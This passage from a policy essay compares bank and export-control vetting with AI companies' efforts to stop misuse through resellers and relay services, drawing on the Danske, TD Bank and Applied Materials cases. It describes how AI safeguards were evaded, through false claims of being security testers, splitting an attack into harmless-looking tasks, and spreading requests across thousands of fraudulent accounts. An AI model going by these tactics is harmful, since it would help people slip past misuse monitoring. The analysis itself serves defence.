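| Access to a hosted model | Yes, by closing the account | Several people can share it, until the account closes |
| A model's outputs | No | Yes, for almost nothing |
| A model's weights | No | Yes, for almost nothing |

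The harm that diverted outputs can do depends on how many the recipient needs. For example, a security firm might pass every check and ask a model for code to exploit a flaw in a hospital's software, and an employee might sell the code that evening. Closing the account the next day would achieve little, because the buyer needed only that one output.

A developer who wants to train a rival model on Claude's answers needs a great many of them. Anthropic accused Chinese developers of collecting answers through more than 16 million exchanges. If Anthropic had cut them off after the first million, they would have kept those answers but not obtained the other 15 million. Fast detection therefore matters a great deal against this kind of copying, but it may not matter at all against the sale of a single exploit.

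The AI company has one remedy that an exporter lacks. If it keeps records of its customers' requests, it knows exactly what the security firm received and can tell the software's maker about the flaw. Once hospitals install the repair, every stolen copy of the exploit becomes much less useful. This works only if somebody discovers the sale and hospitals update promptly, which many don't. There is no equivalent remedy for a dangerous biological design, because people can't be made resistant to it in a week.

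Stolen weights are more like the smuggled servers, since whoever has them can run the model without the supplier's logs, filters or permission. The owner may not notice the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas Sun needed dummies to fill the gaps left by the missing servers. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. If a company publishes the weights itself, diversion by an approved customer is no longer a concern, because anyone can already get them.

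Weights are useless without chips to run them on, so export controls on chips still offer some protection, especially against large-scale use. Training a leading model, or serving one to millions of people, takes many thousands of chips, which a smuggler has to get past customs and hide. But one server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips has about 1.4 terabytes of memory, enough to run the stolen trillion-parameter model for a small group. A smuggler would need to move only that one server, which would cost about $250,000 at the prices Company-1 paid.

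## Resellers and other go-betweens

Suppose the Ohio company sells spare spindles for its jig grinders through a distributor in Singapore. It checks the distributor's owners, office and trading record, finds an honest business and ships 500 spindles. The distributor will sell them over the next two years to factories that haven't ordered yet, so the Ohio company can't know which factories to check against the Entity List.

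A seller that approves a go-between is in effect approving the go-between's customers too, because the go-between decides who else gets the product. The buyer in the Super Micro case allegedly lied about being the end user, but a distributor doesn't need to hide that it resells, because the seller already knows that is its business.

### Distributors and freight forwarders

A distributor buys the goods and chooses its own customers, so it knows who bought each spindle. A freight forwarder arranges transport and usually doesn't own the goods. It may not know what a spindle is for, but it knows where it delivered the box. To trace a spindle, the Ohio company may need records from both firms. The distributor may have an honest reason to refuse to share its records, such as fear that the Ohio company will start selling directly to the distributor's customers.

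The Ohio company can write conditions into the distributor's contract, such as checking every buyer against the Entity List and recording who bought which serial number. The distributor then does the vetting, and its customers may also resell. If ten of its 40 customers are dealers with 20 customers each, approving the distributor allows sales to 230 end users whom the Ohio company has not checked.

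### How one bank moves money for another's customers

Banks have the same problem with foreign payments. A Kenyan dealer paying Larkfield Trading $90,000 for a tractor may use a Nairobi bank that has no branch in the United States. That bank therefore keeps a dollar account, called a *correspondent account*, at a bank in New York and tells the New York bank to pay Larkfield from it.

The New York bank has vetted the Nairobi bank but not the dealer. It can see the amount, the date and the names on the payment. It doesn't have the dealer's passport, and to find out who owns his business or why he is paying, it has to ask the Nairobi bank.

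### Danske Bank Estonia

Danske Bank, the largest bank in Denmark, acquired an Estonian business when it bought Finland's Sampo Bank in 2007. The Estonian branch served many customers who lived outside Estonia, including some in Russia. This account comes mainly from the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which Danske accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in 2022.

Bruun & Hjejle's *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018), by the law firm that led Danske's own investigation, counted about 10,000 non-resident customers between 2007 and 2015. They brought in more than half of the branch's profits. Many were shell companies, and the branch's own staff had set up some of them for a "consulting fee". Several British companies moved millions of dollars through the branch while telling the British company register that they had no income.

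Some customers were themselves go-betweens, such as unregulated money-transfer firms that sent payments for clients the branch couldn't identify. An American bank might therefore be three steps away from the person whose money it was moving.

The branch held dollar accounts at three American banks, which the Justice Department calls U.S. Banks 1, 2 and 3. The banks required information about the branch's controls and customers, regular updates, and answers to questions about particular payments. But they depended on Danske for most of what they knew about the people behind the payments.

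U.S. Bank 1 had an early chance to discover the problem when its staff visited Estonia in September 2008. Branch employees told them, falsely, that every customer had to attend a meeting in Estonia. But they admitted that some customers were shell companies whose owners wanted to stay hidden, and that the branch checked transactions by hand. If U.S. Bank 1 asked about a customer, they said, the branch would advise the customer to split its business among two or three companies to avoid U.S. Bank 1's monitoring. When U.S. Bank 1 objected, Danske executives replied that it had misunderstood. They promised automatic monitoring by the end of 2009, but the branch never got it.

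In December 2011, U.S. Bank 1 asked the branch about a shell company that seemed to be dealing with parties under US sanctions. The branch named the owner but did not mention the owner's three other accounts. Two months later, U.S. Bank 1 told the branch to stop sending the company's payments, and the branch replied that the company no longer had an account. That was true, but the owner still banked there through three other shell companies. One employee of U.S. Bank 1 later changed its procedures so that a bank dropping a suspicious customer had to confirm in writing that it had dropped the owner too.

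U.S. Bank 1 decided in 2013 to stop serving the branch, but let it close the account voluntarily because the bank wanted to keep its relationship with Danske. The Justice Department does not name the bank, but Global Witness reports that JP Morgan ended its relationship with the branch that year because of the branch's non-resident customers.

The quiet exit made it easier for Danske to find a replacement. Danske told U.S. Bank 3 that it wanted to concentrate its payments with fewer providers, and the branch wrote on a form that it had no high-risk customers. Danske's head of compliance knew of gaps in the branch's controls but reasoned that U.S. Bank 3's screening would reject bad payments, while U.S. Bank 3 was relying on Danske's controls.

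In July 2014, U.S. Bank 3 cancelled a visit to Estonia after Danske reassured it. In May 2015, U.S. Bank 3 asked Danske not to send shell companies' payments through its account. Danske kept sending them. It also took payments that U.S. Bank 2 no longer wanted to handle and rerouted them through the same account.

Employees of the American banks said they would have acted differently if they had known the truth. An executive at U.S. Bank 1 said he would have tried to "pull the plug" if he had known that the monitoring wasn't automatic. But his colleagues had heard in 2008 that it wasn't, and in 2013 the bank was still taking Danske's word that the monitoring had become automatic.

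### The sums and the penalties

The published totals for the Danske case measure different things:

| What the figure covers | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Non-residents' transactions through the three American banks | 2007–2016 | About $160 billion |
| The part through U.S. Bank 1 in its last years | 2011–2013 | $34 billion |
| The part through U.S. Bank 3 | 2013–2016 | About $3.8 billion |
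| Transactions through the United States after a whistleblower's warning | 2014–2016 | About $40 billion |
| Money that entered and left customers' accounts, in all currencies | 2007–2015 | About €200 billion |

None of these figures is an estimate of money laundering. Bruun & Hjejle expected a large part of the payments to be suspicious but did not estimate how much. Its investigators had examined about 6,200 customers by September 2018 and judged the vast majority suspicious. They had started with the customers who showed the most warning signs, so the result doesn't apply to all 10,000. The branch had reported only 653 of its non-resident customers to the Estonian authorities.

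Danske pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to forfeit $2.059 billion, with credit for about $850 million in payments to other authorities, according to the US Department of Justice's *Danske Bank Pleads Guilty to Fraud on U.S. Banks*. The charge concerned what Danske had told the American banks, so prosecutors did not need to prove that any particular payment was the proceeds of crime. The court also imposed three years' probation (Willkie, *Danske Bank sentenced to three years’ probation and forfeiture of $2 billion*, 2023). Danske Bank (2025) announced in December 2025 that the probation had ended.

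Danske Bank estimated its gross income from these customers at 1.5 billion Danish kroner, or about $215 million at seven kroner to the dollar. The forfeiture was nearly ten times as much. Even with a penalty that large, a bank that thought its chance of being caught was below one in ten might still have expected to profit.

Prosecutors had less success against individuals. Danish prosecutors dropped their case against six former Danske Bank employees because they found no gross negligence (ERR News, *Denmark drops money laundering charges against six Danske Bank suspects*). Six former employees of the bank's Estonian branch went on trial in Estonia in November 2023, and all pleaded not guilty (The Baltic Times, *Former employees of Danske Bank's Estonian branch plead not guilty*, 2023).

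### What the rules ask of the middle bank

Under the Financial Action Task Force's Recommendation 13, a bank that provides a correspondent account to a foreign bank has to vet that bank. It must learn about the foreign bank's business and reputation, assess the foreign bank's controls against money laundering and get approval from its own senior management. International standards don't require it to vet each of the foreign bank's customers as well. That would duplicate the foreign bank's work, and few banks would offer correspondent accounts if they had to do it.

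The standard is stricter when the foreign bank's customers can use the correspondent account directly. The bank providing the account must then satisfy itself that the foreign bank has checked those customers and can supply information about them on request.

The United States imposed similar duties through the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001. The Act also banned correspondent accounts for shell banks, which have no physical presence in any country and belong to no supervised banking group. American banks must find out whether certain riskier foreign banks let other foreign banks use their correspondent accounts.

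The middle bank's job is to check its own customers and answer questions about them honestly. Banks must also pass on the payer's details with a transfer. In the United States, this rule applies to transfers of $3,000 or more, and the details include the payer's name, address and account number.

These rules would have worked reasonably well if Danske had told the truth. Estonia's regulator found in 2007 that the branch's written policies were "mostly in compliance" with the law but that the branch followed them only "formally". An American bank that read the policies would have been reassured. Including the payer's name with each payment didn't help much either, because the payer was often a shell company.

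### Lawful AI go-betweens and relay services

Much of the legitimate AI business also runs through go-betweens. Amazon and other cloud platforms sell access to Anthropic's models alongside their own services. A software firm may build a tool that sends lawyers' questions to Claude, so the lawyers need no account with Anthropic. Aggregators offer many companies' models through a single connection. Qian describes one aggregator, OpenRouter, as charging standard rates under open agreements with its suppliers.

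A relay service does a similar job but disguises its customers' requests as the account holder's own. In China, where such services are called "transfer stations", some advertise openly and compete on price.

When requests come through a relay service, an AI company can know less about who its users are than the New York bank knows about the Kenyan dealer. The bank at least gets a payer's name, even if it belongs to a shell company. The AI company sees the full text of every request but may not have the writer's name. The relay service also has less to lose than Danske, which had a banking licence and billions of dollars that a court could take. A small relay service may have neither.

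### The harvesting of Claude's answers

The best-documented use of relay services is to collect training data. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic believes that the 16 million exchanges it traced to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts were unauthorised distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed them to three Chinese developers:

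| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the three |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 21% |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for very little of the traffic. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, its accounts averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the per-account average across all three developers.

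Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the developers using internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It matched some of Moonshot's traffic to senior employees' public profiles. This is more than guesswork, but Anthropic competes with all three companies, produced the counts itself, and published its conclusions without the underlying records.

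The developers got access through commercial relay services. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers, which Anthropic says made the harvesting harder to detect. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House both misread relay services as something a few Chinese laboratories designed for harvesting, when they serve a much larger market. Her description of the market is convincing, but Anthropic does call the services commercial resellers. The mixing may simply be a result of having many customers.

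Anthropic also reported that people had set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, start-ups and security research, and it tightened the checks on all three. A programme that gives some customers easier terms will also attract people who want to resell their access.

### What relayed access costs

Qian found that relay services usually charge one yuan for usage that Anthropic sells for a dollar, a discount of about 86% at seven yuan to the dollar. A Chinese user reports in *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?* that dozens of services on Taobao charge between a tenth and a fifth of the official price.

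Relay services charge less than a reseller that paid list price could charge for the same product. According to Qian, they exploit discounts and share flat-price subscriptions among many users, and some use accounts bought with stolen credit cards. Relay services may also sell records of their customers' requests, although she couldn't verify how often this happens.

Some relay services secretly substitute a cheaper model. Qian cites an audit of 17 services in which researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center found that a model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, whereas the real one scored about 84%. Some people who pay to get around Anthropic's restrictions may therefore never reach Claude.

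The customers include students, professors, hobbyists and software companies, along with smaller resellers who buy in bulk. Nobody has published a reliable count. Qian notes that Singapore led the world in Claude use per person in April 2026. This is weak evidence that many Chinese users connect through Singapore, because the country is also rich and has many technology companies.

Most of these customers probably want help with ordinary programming, but some criminals use resellers too. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. The attacks have hit several sectors, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal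 API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An API is the connection through which one program uses another.

The agency did not say how many attackers used resellers and how many used open models, which anyone can download and run. The split matters because shutting down every relay service would not stop attackers for whom an open model is good enough. It would do more against those who need a stronger model that runs only on its developer's servers.

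### Which answers survive a dishonest go-between

AI companies could borrow at least four answers from finance and trade:

| Answer | If the go-between is honest | If the go-between is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Pass on each user's identity | Lets the AI company block one user without cutting off the rest | Fails unless the AI company contacts users itself |
| Audit the reseller | Finds careless checks | Works only if the auditor can see the files, and misses hidden resellers |
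| Forbid onward sale | Keeps access with the approved customer | Fails by itself, but justifies closing the account |
| Limit volume | Limits the damage from one bad user | Still works on each account, but more accounts get round it |

A software firm could give each user a permanent code and attach it to that user's requests. The AI company could then notice if one user kept asking for exploits, and would need the user's name only if something went wrong. But a relay service could invent the codes, just as Danske's branch gave false answers about its customers.

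The AI company could test the codes by asking randomly chosen users to verify their identity with it directly. If a tenth of a reseller's users were fictitious, 30 random checks would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. A relay service that expected the test could still pay stand-ins to take it, but it would need many of them and would not know which users the AI company would choose.

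Danske's case shows that an audit's findings can depend heavily on who does it. Branch employees did most of the early internal audits, which found little wrong. After the whistleblower's warning, a team from Danske's head office visited the branch in early 2014 and confirmed within a few days that some customers were shell companies with false or incomplete files. U.S. Bank 3, by contrast, mostly sent questionnaires.

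An AI company should therefore ask to see a reseller's customer files and choose which ones to read. This would catch a cloud platform that had become careless, but not a relay service that poses as an ordinary software firm, because the AI company wouldn't know to audit it.

**Bans on onward sale.** OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict the resale of their cybersecurity access, and an established security firm has good reason to obey. A relay service already breaks the rules by operating, so a ban is unlikely to deter it. The ban is still useful because it lets the AI company close an account for reselling without proving that any user did harm. But someone has to look for violations. After U.S. Bank 3 asked Danske to keep shell companies' payments out of its account, Danske sent more of them.

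An AI company can limit the number of requests per account without relying on a go-between's honesty, because it can count the requests itself. But a go-between can get around the limit by using many accounts. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, a network of 20,000 accounts could still collect 16 million answers in eight days. Danske's branch similarly advised customers to divide their business among several companies.

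Usage limits may do more to raise a relay service's prices. If ten people share a $200 subscription, each pays $20. If the limit allows only as much use as one busy programmer needs, the relay service has to buy ten subscriptions for them and loses most of its discount. Many hobbyists would then leave, but a criminal who needs a single exploit would still pay full price and stay well below the limit.

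An AI company that finds a relay account should also look for the operator's other accounts, or it will repeat U.S. Bank 1's mistake of stopping one shell company while the owner used three more. The accounts Anthropic linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, which suggested they belonged together. Anthropic also shares such clues with other AI companies and cloud platforms. U.S. Bank 3 got no such warning about Danske's branch before opening the account.

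## Monitoring customers after they are approved

If Larkfield Trading receives an unexplained $2 million and forwards it the same afternoon, its bank has reason to ask questions. But a large bank handles millions of payments a day, so software has to flag these payments before anyone reviews Larkfield's file.

The software runs payments through a set of rules, which banks call scenarios. One rule might flag money that leaves an account within a day of arriving, and another a run of cash deposits just under $10,000. Some banks also use statistical models that learn what is normal for each customer. When a payment matches a rule, the software raises an alert and an analyst looks for an innocent explanation. If the analyst doesn't find one, the bank investigates and may send FinCEN a suspicious activity report.

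The report doesn't stop the payment. A bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts, so Larkfield's $2 million could be several countries away before FinCEN hears of it.

### How many reports lead anywhere

According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), American banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. They also filed 21.5 million currency transaction reports, which the law requires whenever a customer makes cash transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day, even if nothing seems suspicious.

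The best figures on what happens before and after a bank files a suspicious activity report are old and come from the banks' own lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute. Its *Getting to Effectiveness* covers 19 large and midsize banks in 2017. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Some of the banks also recorded whether law enforcement followed up, and the median bank among them received questions about 4% of its reports. If that rate held for all 19, law enforcement made about 26,000 inquiries, or one for every 625 alerts.

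Banks would like to file fewer reports, so their lobby has a reason to publish a low number. The 4% figure also leaves out investigators who read a report in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. But the government can't offer a better figure, because GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the reports are. For cash reports, though, GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that about 5.4% of those filed from 2014 to 2023 were opened, counting only access through FinCEN's own portal.

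A stricter test is whether a report started an investigation. FinCEN's review includes this figure only for the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), who opened 11.7% of their fiscal 2025 cases because of a bank filing. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, Anthony (2026) estimates that the IRS opened about 2,631 cases in all, and that bank filings of every kind started about 275 of them. But 11.7% of 2,631 is about 308. The 275 matches the share that began with a suspicious activity report, so it should be compared with the 4.8 million reports of that kind rather than all 28.7 million filings. That is still only one investigation for every 17,500 reports, though it counts only one agency's investigations.

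The FBI's figures are broader. FinCEN counted about 20,000 suspicious activity reports that named the subject of an investigation in five FBI programmes, including financial crime and terrorism. These made up 0.4% of the year's total.

Banks have little reason to limit how many customers they report. A bank that fails to report a money launderer risks a large fine, while reporting an honest customer only takes paperwork. Takáts (2006) argues in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* that if fines are too high, banks report transactions that are less and less suspicious, and investigators find it harder to tell which reports matter.

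Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, compared the reports filed in 28 EU countries between 2006 and 2014 with convictions over the following years. Countries that filed more reports convicted more people, with diminishing returns. But reports and convictions were both rising across the EU, and once the researchers accounted for that trend, an increase in a country's reports was not reliably followed by more convictions. The study counted only convictions for money laundering, so it would miss a report that helped convict someone of drug dealing.

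### TD Bank

All these figures hold only if the software checks the payments. At TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, the software did not check most payments. Most of this account comes from the US Department of Justice's statement of facts, which TD accepted when it pleaded guilty in October 2024.

Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD's software did not check 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion, which was 92% of the bank's transactions and 74% of their value. TD had excluded most cheques, transfers between its own accounts, and everything that went through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and bill payments within the United States. Most of these transactions were presumably legitimate. But TD had made the main exclusions by about 2011 and never systematically reviewed them, although its staff repeatedly proposed ways to cover what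 was excluded.

The rules TD did use were out of date. From 2014 until late 2022, TD added none and removed at least nine. It began offering Zelle, a service for sending money by phone, in April 2017, but screened no Zelle payments until March 2020. In August 2020 it applied two rules designed for wire transfers, which flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days. Personal customers could move only $10,000 through Zelle in 30 days, so the rules would almost never raise an alert. TD nevertheless told its regulator that it was monitoring Zelle.

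Cost was the main reason. Senior executives expected every department's budget to stay flat, and each new rule would have generated more alerts for staff to review. TD spent less on its American anti-money-laundering work in fiscal 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26%.

The most successful launderer, Da Ying Sze, was known to staff as David. He moved about $474 million through TD between January 2018 and February 2021, much of it in cash. He had tried other banks and found TD the most permissive. On 21 July 2020 he carried out a $372,000 cash transaction at a branch in midtown New York while the account's owner sat in the background, and another for $290,000 at a different branch. He gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards.

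Bank staff noticed David without better software. Tellers complained about him, and one branch manager told another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL." TD also filed the required cash reports, but more than 500 of them did not name David as the person handing over the money, so an investigator who searched for him would not have found those reports.

Another network posed as a jewellery business and moved about $123 million through at least five shell companies. TD knew the companies were connected, because the same people signed for all of them, but it reported nothing until law enforcement contacted it in April 2022, after nearly $120 million had gone through. In all, launderers moved at least $671 million through the bank.

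TD was also slow to act on the problems it noticed, according to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024). TD neither admitted nor denied the parts of the order that go beyond its guilty plea. In 2018 it had a backlog of more than 70,000 alerts. Until about the summer of 2019, a single employee reviewed every request to close a retail account. Between 2018 and 2021, customers whom staff wanted to drop received more than $5 billion while the closures were pending. Investigators asked in October 2018 to close the accounts of an Ecuadorian brokerage with over $200 million in suspicious activity, and TD closed them in July 2019. As with the failed inspections that BIS never followed up, customers carried on after someone had spotted a problem.

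### How much criminal money is stopped

Two estimates of how much criminal money the authorities intercept dominate the debate. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011) put the money available for laundering through the financial system at about $1.6 trillion in 2009, and concluded that the authorities seize or freeze much less than 1% of what criminals launder, probably about 0.2%. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) put the share at less than 0.1%. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), Pol compares about $3 billion intercepted each year with an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, and puts the cost to banks and other businesses at more than $300 billion.

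Pol's percentage is lower than the UN's mostly because Pol divides by everything criminals earn, while the UN divides by the part they launder. The UN's 0.2% of $1.6 trillion is $3.2 billion, nearly the same sum as Pol's, so the lower percentage doesn't mean that the system got worse.

Defenders of the system reply that nobody knows the total, and the UN agrees, warning that every method of estimating it has serious weaknesses. But the estimate would have to be wildly wrong to change the conclusion. If $3.2 billion were 10% of laundered money, criminals would have laundered only $32 billion in 2009, yet the UN estimates that cocaine dealers alone made $84 billion in gross profit that year.

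Seizures also don't measure deterrence. Someone who fears an alert may keep the money at home, pay a professional to launder it or decide against the crime, and the authorities seize nothing in any of these cases. But if deterrence were strong, laundering should have become harder or more expensive. Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that it had, or that laundering was declining. David's gift cards suggest that laundering was very cheap at one large bank.

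The best defence of bank reports is that they help with investigations that began some other way. Nazzari and Reuter accept that the system helps the authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises. In a GAO survey of six federal agencies, more than 72% of staff said they had used bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. In 88.6% of the criminal cases the IRS opened in fiscal 2025, the main subject had at least one bank filing, and the FBI connects 2,795 convictions that year to such filings. It is hard to know how many of those convictions depended on the filings, because anyone who deals in cash will probably have a few. Anthony recounts a former FinCEN director's story that the FBI found the filings a good place to get a suspect's verified name and address.

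Even so, 88.6% is much higher than 11.7%. Bank monitoring seems to be more useful for giving investigators records to search once they have a suspect than for identifying suspects in the first place.

### Rare offenders and false alarms

When offenders are rare, even a good monitor can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose an AI company has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 100 are planning something dangerous. Its monitor is better than most, flagging 90% of the dangerous customers and only 1% of the others. It will catch 90 of the 100, but it will also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless customers. Fewer than 1% of its 10,089 alerts will be correct.

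In general, if *b* is the share of customers who are bad, *c* the chance of flagging a bad one and *f* the chance of flagging a good one, the share of alerts that are right is:

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The same monitor gives different results in a vetted access tier of 5,000 customers:

| | All customers | Vetted tier | Vetted tier, stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
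| Bad customers | 100 | 5 | 1 |
| Expected true alerts | 90 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Expected false alerts | 9,999 | 50 | 50 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 0.9% | 8% | 1.8% |

The tier's 8% share of correct alerts comes from assuming that one in 1,000 of its customers is bad, compared with one in 10,000 overall, and not from vetting. That assumption could easily be true, since a tier that helps people write exploits will attract people who want to use them. If a stricter check left only one bad customer in the tier, less than 2% of the alerts would be correct, so a low share may mean that the vetting is working.

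The tier's main advantage is that it raises only about 55 alerts. At an hour each, one analyst could review them in a week and a half, whereas the 10,089 alerts from all customers would take more than five years. The company could spend a whole day on each alert in the tier.

The table may overstate the monitor's accuracy, because penetration testers routinely ask for exploits. Software that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary customers could wrongly flag 20% of honest testers. The tier would then produce about 1,000 false alerts, and fewer than one in 200 alerts would be correct. To avoid this, the monitor would have to compare each request with the customer's declared work, as a bank compares Larkfield's payments with what Larkfield told it about tractors.

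### Reading the requests

An AI company can read a customer's requests and the model's answers, so it doesn't have to guess what the customer is doing from the amounts and dates of transactions, as a bank does. This is the biggest improvement on bank monitoring, and it would help a lot in spotting customers whose requests don't match the research they declared.

It helps less with network security, where a tester and a criminal may send the same request. An analyst would have to ask for the signed permission and call the system's owner to confirm it, which is feasible for 55 alerts but not for 10,000.

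An AI company can also cut off a customer at once, just as TD could have frozen David's accounts in an afternoon. The bank lacked the staff and the will to do so, and an AI company that earns money from a suspicious customer may hesitate for the same reasons. One remedy is to suspend a tier member's riskiest capabilities automatically when an alert comes in and restore them after review, so that the customer can't keep using them while the alert sits in a backlog.

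Customers can avoid alerts by splitting up their activity. Launderers do this by making several cash deposits, each below the $10,000 limit, which banks call *structuring*. Among the banks in the Bank Policy Institute survey that recorded what their alerts were about, 18% of alerts concerned structuring. If an AI company flags any account that makes ten worrying requests in a week, an intruder with 40 such requests can make eight from each of five accounts. The company can catch this only if it links the accounts and adds up their requests.

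An AI company can't add up the requests a customer sends to its competitors. American law lets banks share suspicions with one another, and more than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to do so. Yet only about 65,500 suspicious activity reports, or 1.4% of the total, mentioned such sharing in fiscal 2025. AI companies already exchange some clues about harmful accounts, but the banks' experience suggests that permission to share doesn't by itself lead to much sharing.

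### What AI companies have caught

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money for not publishing it. That November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude in a more sophisticated campaign against about 30 organisations, and that a few of the attacks had succeeded. The group's members told Claude that they worked for a security firm testing defences, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. After Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, it spent about ten days investigating the extent of the campaign and banning accounts as it found them.

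OpenAI had by October 2025 reported disrupting more than 40 networks of misusers since February 2024. Anthropic's 2026 report added further cases.

Monitoring therefore catches serious offenders, including some who disguise harmful work as defence and split it into pieces. In both of Anthropic's 2025 cases, though, it caught them after they had broken into somebody's computer network. The reports also describe only the misuse the companies found, so they can't show what share of the total that is. Whether finding forty networks is a good result depends on how many there were.

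Banks can find some of what their rules miss through *threshold testing*. Staff review activity that fell just short of triggering a rule and check whether the bank should have reported any of it. If it should have reported much of it, the rule is too loose. TD tested only one of its roughly 40 rules this way between 2018 and 2022. An AI company could similarly review a random sample of requests that its monitor passed. It could also pay testers to misuse accounts without telling the monitoring staff, then count how many of those accounts the staff catch. If they caught 12 of 40, the company would know it was missing most misuse of that kind.

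Sampling requires stored requests, and AI companies promise some customers not to keep any. Software can still check these customers' requests as they arrive and block the most harmful ones. But nobody can later review a month of small tasks to see what they added up to, or search past requests after a hospital reports a break-in. If the main benefit of bank monitoring is the records it creates, AI companies give up that benefit with these customers.

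Many exempt customers have a good reason for the exemption, such as a hospital's duty to protect its patients' files. The exemption is harder to justify for a customer who also wants help writing exploits, but Anthropic lets some organisations have both. It could instead have them choose between the exemption and the stronger tier, or keep only the requests that its software flags. It should also review each exemption every year, which TD failed to do with the payments it left unmonitored.

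## Why vetters let bad customers in and turn good ones away

When a vetter accepts a bad customer or refuses a good one, other people bear most of the harm. If Larkfield Trading is laundering money, it still pays its bank's fees until somebody finds out. If it is an honest importer and the bank turns it away, the bank loses the fees, but Larkfield may go out of business. AI companies also earn money from bad customers. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

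Suppose a bank cares only about profit. Let *g* be what a customer earns it in a year, *b* the chance that the customer is a criminal, *q* the chance that the authorities catch the bank serving a criminal, and *P* the penalty. The bank keeps the customer if:

*g* > *bqP*

Here are two hypothetical customers, assuming a $50 million penalty and a 5% chance of being caught:

| Customer | Yearly profit to the bank | Chance it is criminal | Expected penalty | Bank's choice |
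|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large trading group | $2,000,000 | 10% | $250,000 | Keep |
| Small charity working in Somalia | $1,000 | 0.1% | $2,500 | Drop |

The trading group is 100 times as likely as the charity to be criminal, but the bank keeps the group and drops the charity. A $500 million penalty would make the bank drop the trading group too, along with every customer that is as safe as the charity but earns the bank less than $25,000 a year.

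### What Applied Materials stood to lose

Applied Materials, a Californian company, makes ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon during chip-making. One of its big customers was SMIC, a partly state-owned Chinese chipmaker. In September 2020, BIS told Applied that it needed a licence to sell SMIC this equipment, and in December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List.

While Applied waited for the licences it had requested, it sent partly built machines and the remaining parts to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished the machines and shipped them to SMIC without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* lists 54 such shipments between March 2021 and June 2022, plus two attempts, worth about $126 million in all.

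The order also shows how much pressure Applied was under. Losing the implanter sales would have cost it $112 million to $150 million a year, and losing all of SMIC's business would have cost it more than $1 billion a year. Applied knew that foreign rivals could quickly produce most of what it sold to SMIC. One manager warned in January 2021 that several were already "knocking on their door".

In February 2026, Applied agreed to pay $252.5 million. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) calls this the legal maximum, twice the value of the shipments. According to Supply Chain Dive, BIS ranks it as its second-largest "stand-alone" penalty, behind the $300 million Seagate paid in 2023 for shipping disk drives to Huawei. Applied's penalty equals about three and a half days of its fiscal 2022 revenue.

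The table compares it with two other penalties. The last column assumes that the exporters made 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales and that all of Danske's gross income was profit. A company that thought its chance of being caught was lower than the figure in that column could still expect to gain.

| Case | Business involved | Penalty | Break-even chance of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|
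| Applied Materials, 2026 | $126 million in shipments | $252.5 million | 15% |
| Cadence, 2025 | $45.3 million in exports | Over $140 million | 10% |
| Danske Bank, 2022 | About $215 million in gross income | $2.059 billion | 10% |

The first row may overstate how strong a deterrent Applied's penalty was. If the Korean shipments helped keep all of SMIC's business, Applied would have earned about $375 million from 15 months of that business at the same margin. It would then have made a profit even if it had been certain to pay the penalty. The law bases the maximum penalty only on the value of the illegal shipments, however much the rest of the relationship is worth.

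A bank's gain can be harder to measure. TD Bank paid about $3 billion in 2024, largely for leaving most of its transactions unmonitored. The fees it earned from launderers were probably tiny by comparison, but it had also saved years of spending on staff and software. For $3 billion, it could have employed 3,000 analysts at $100,000 a year for ten years.

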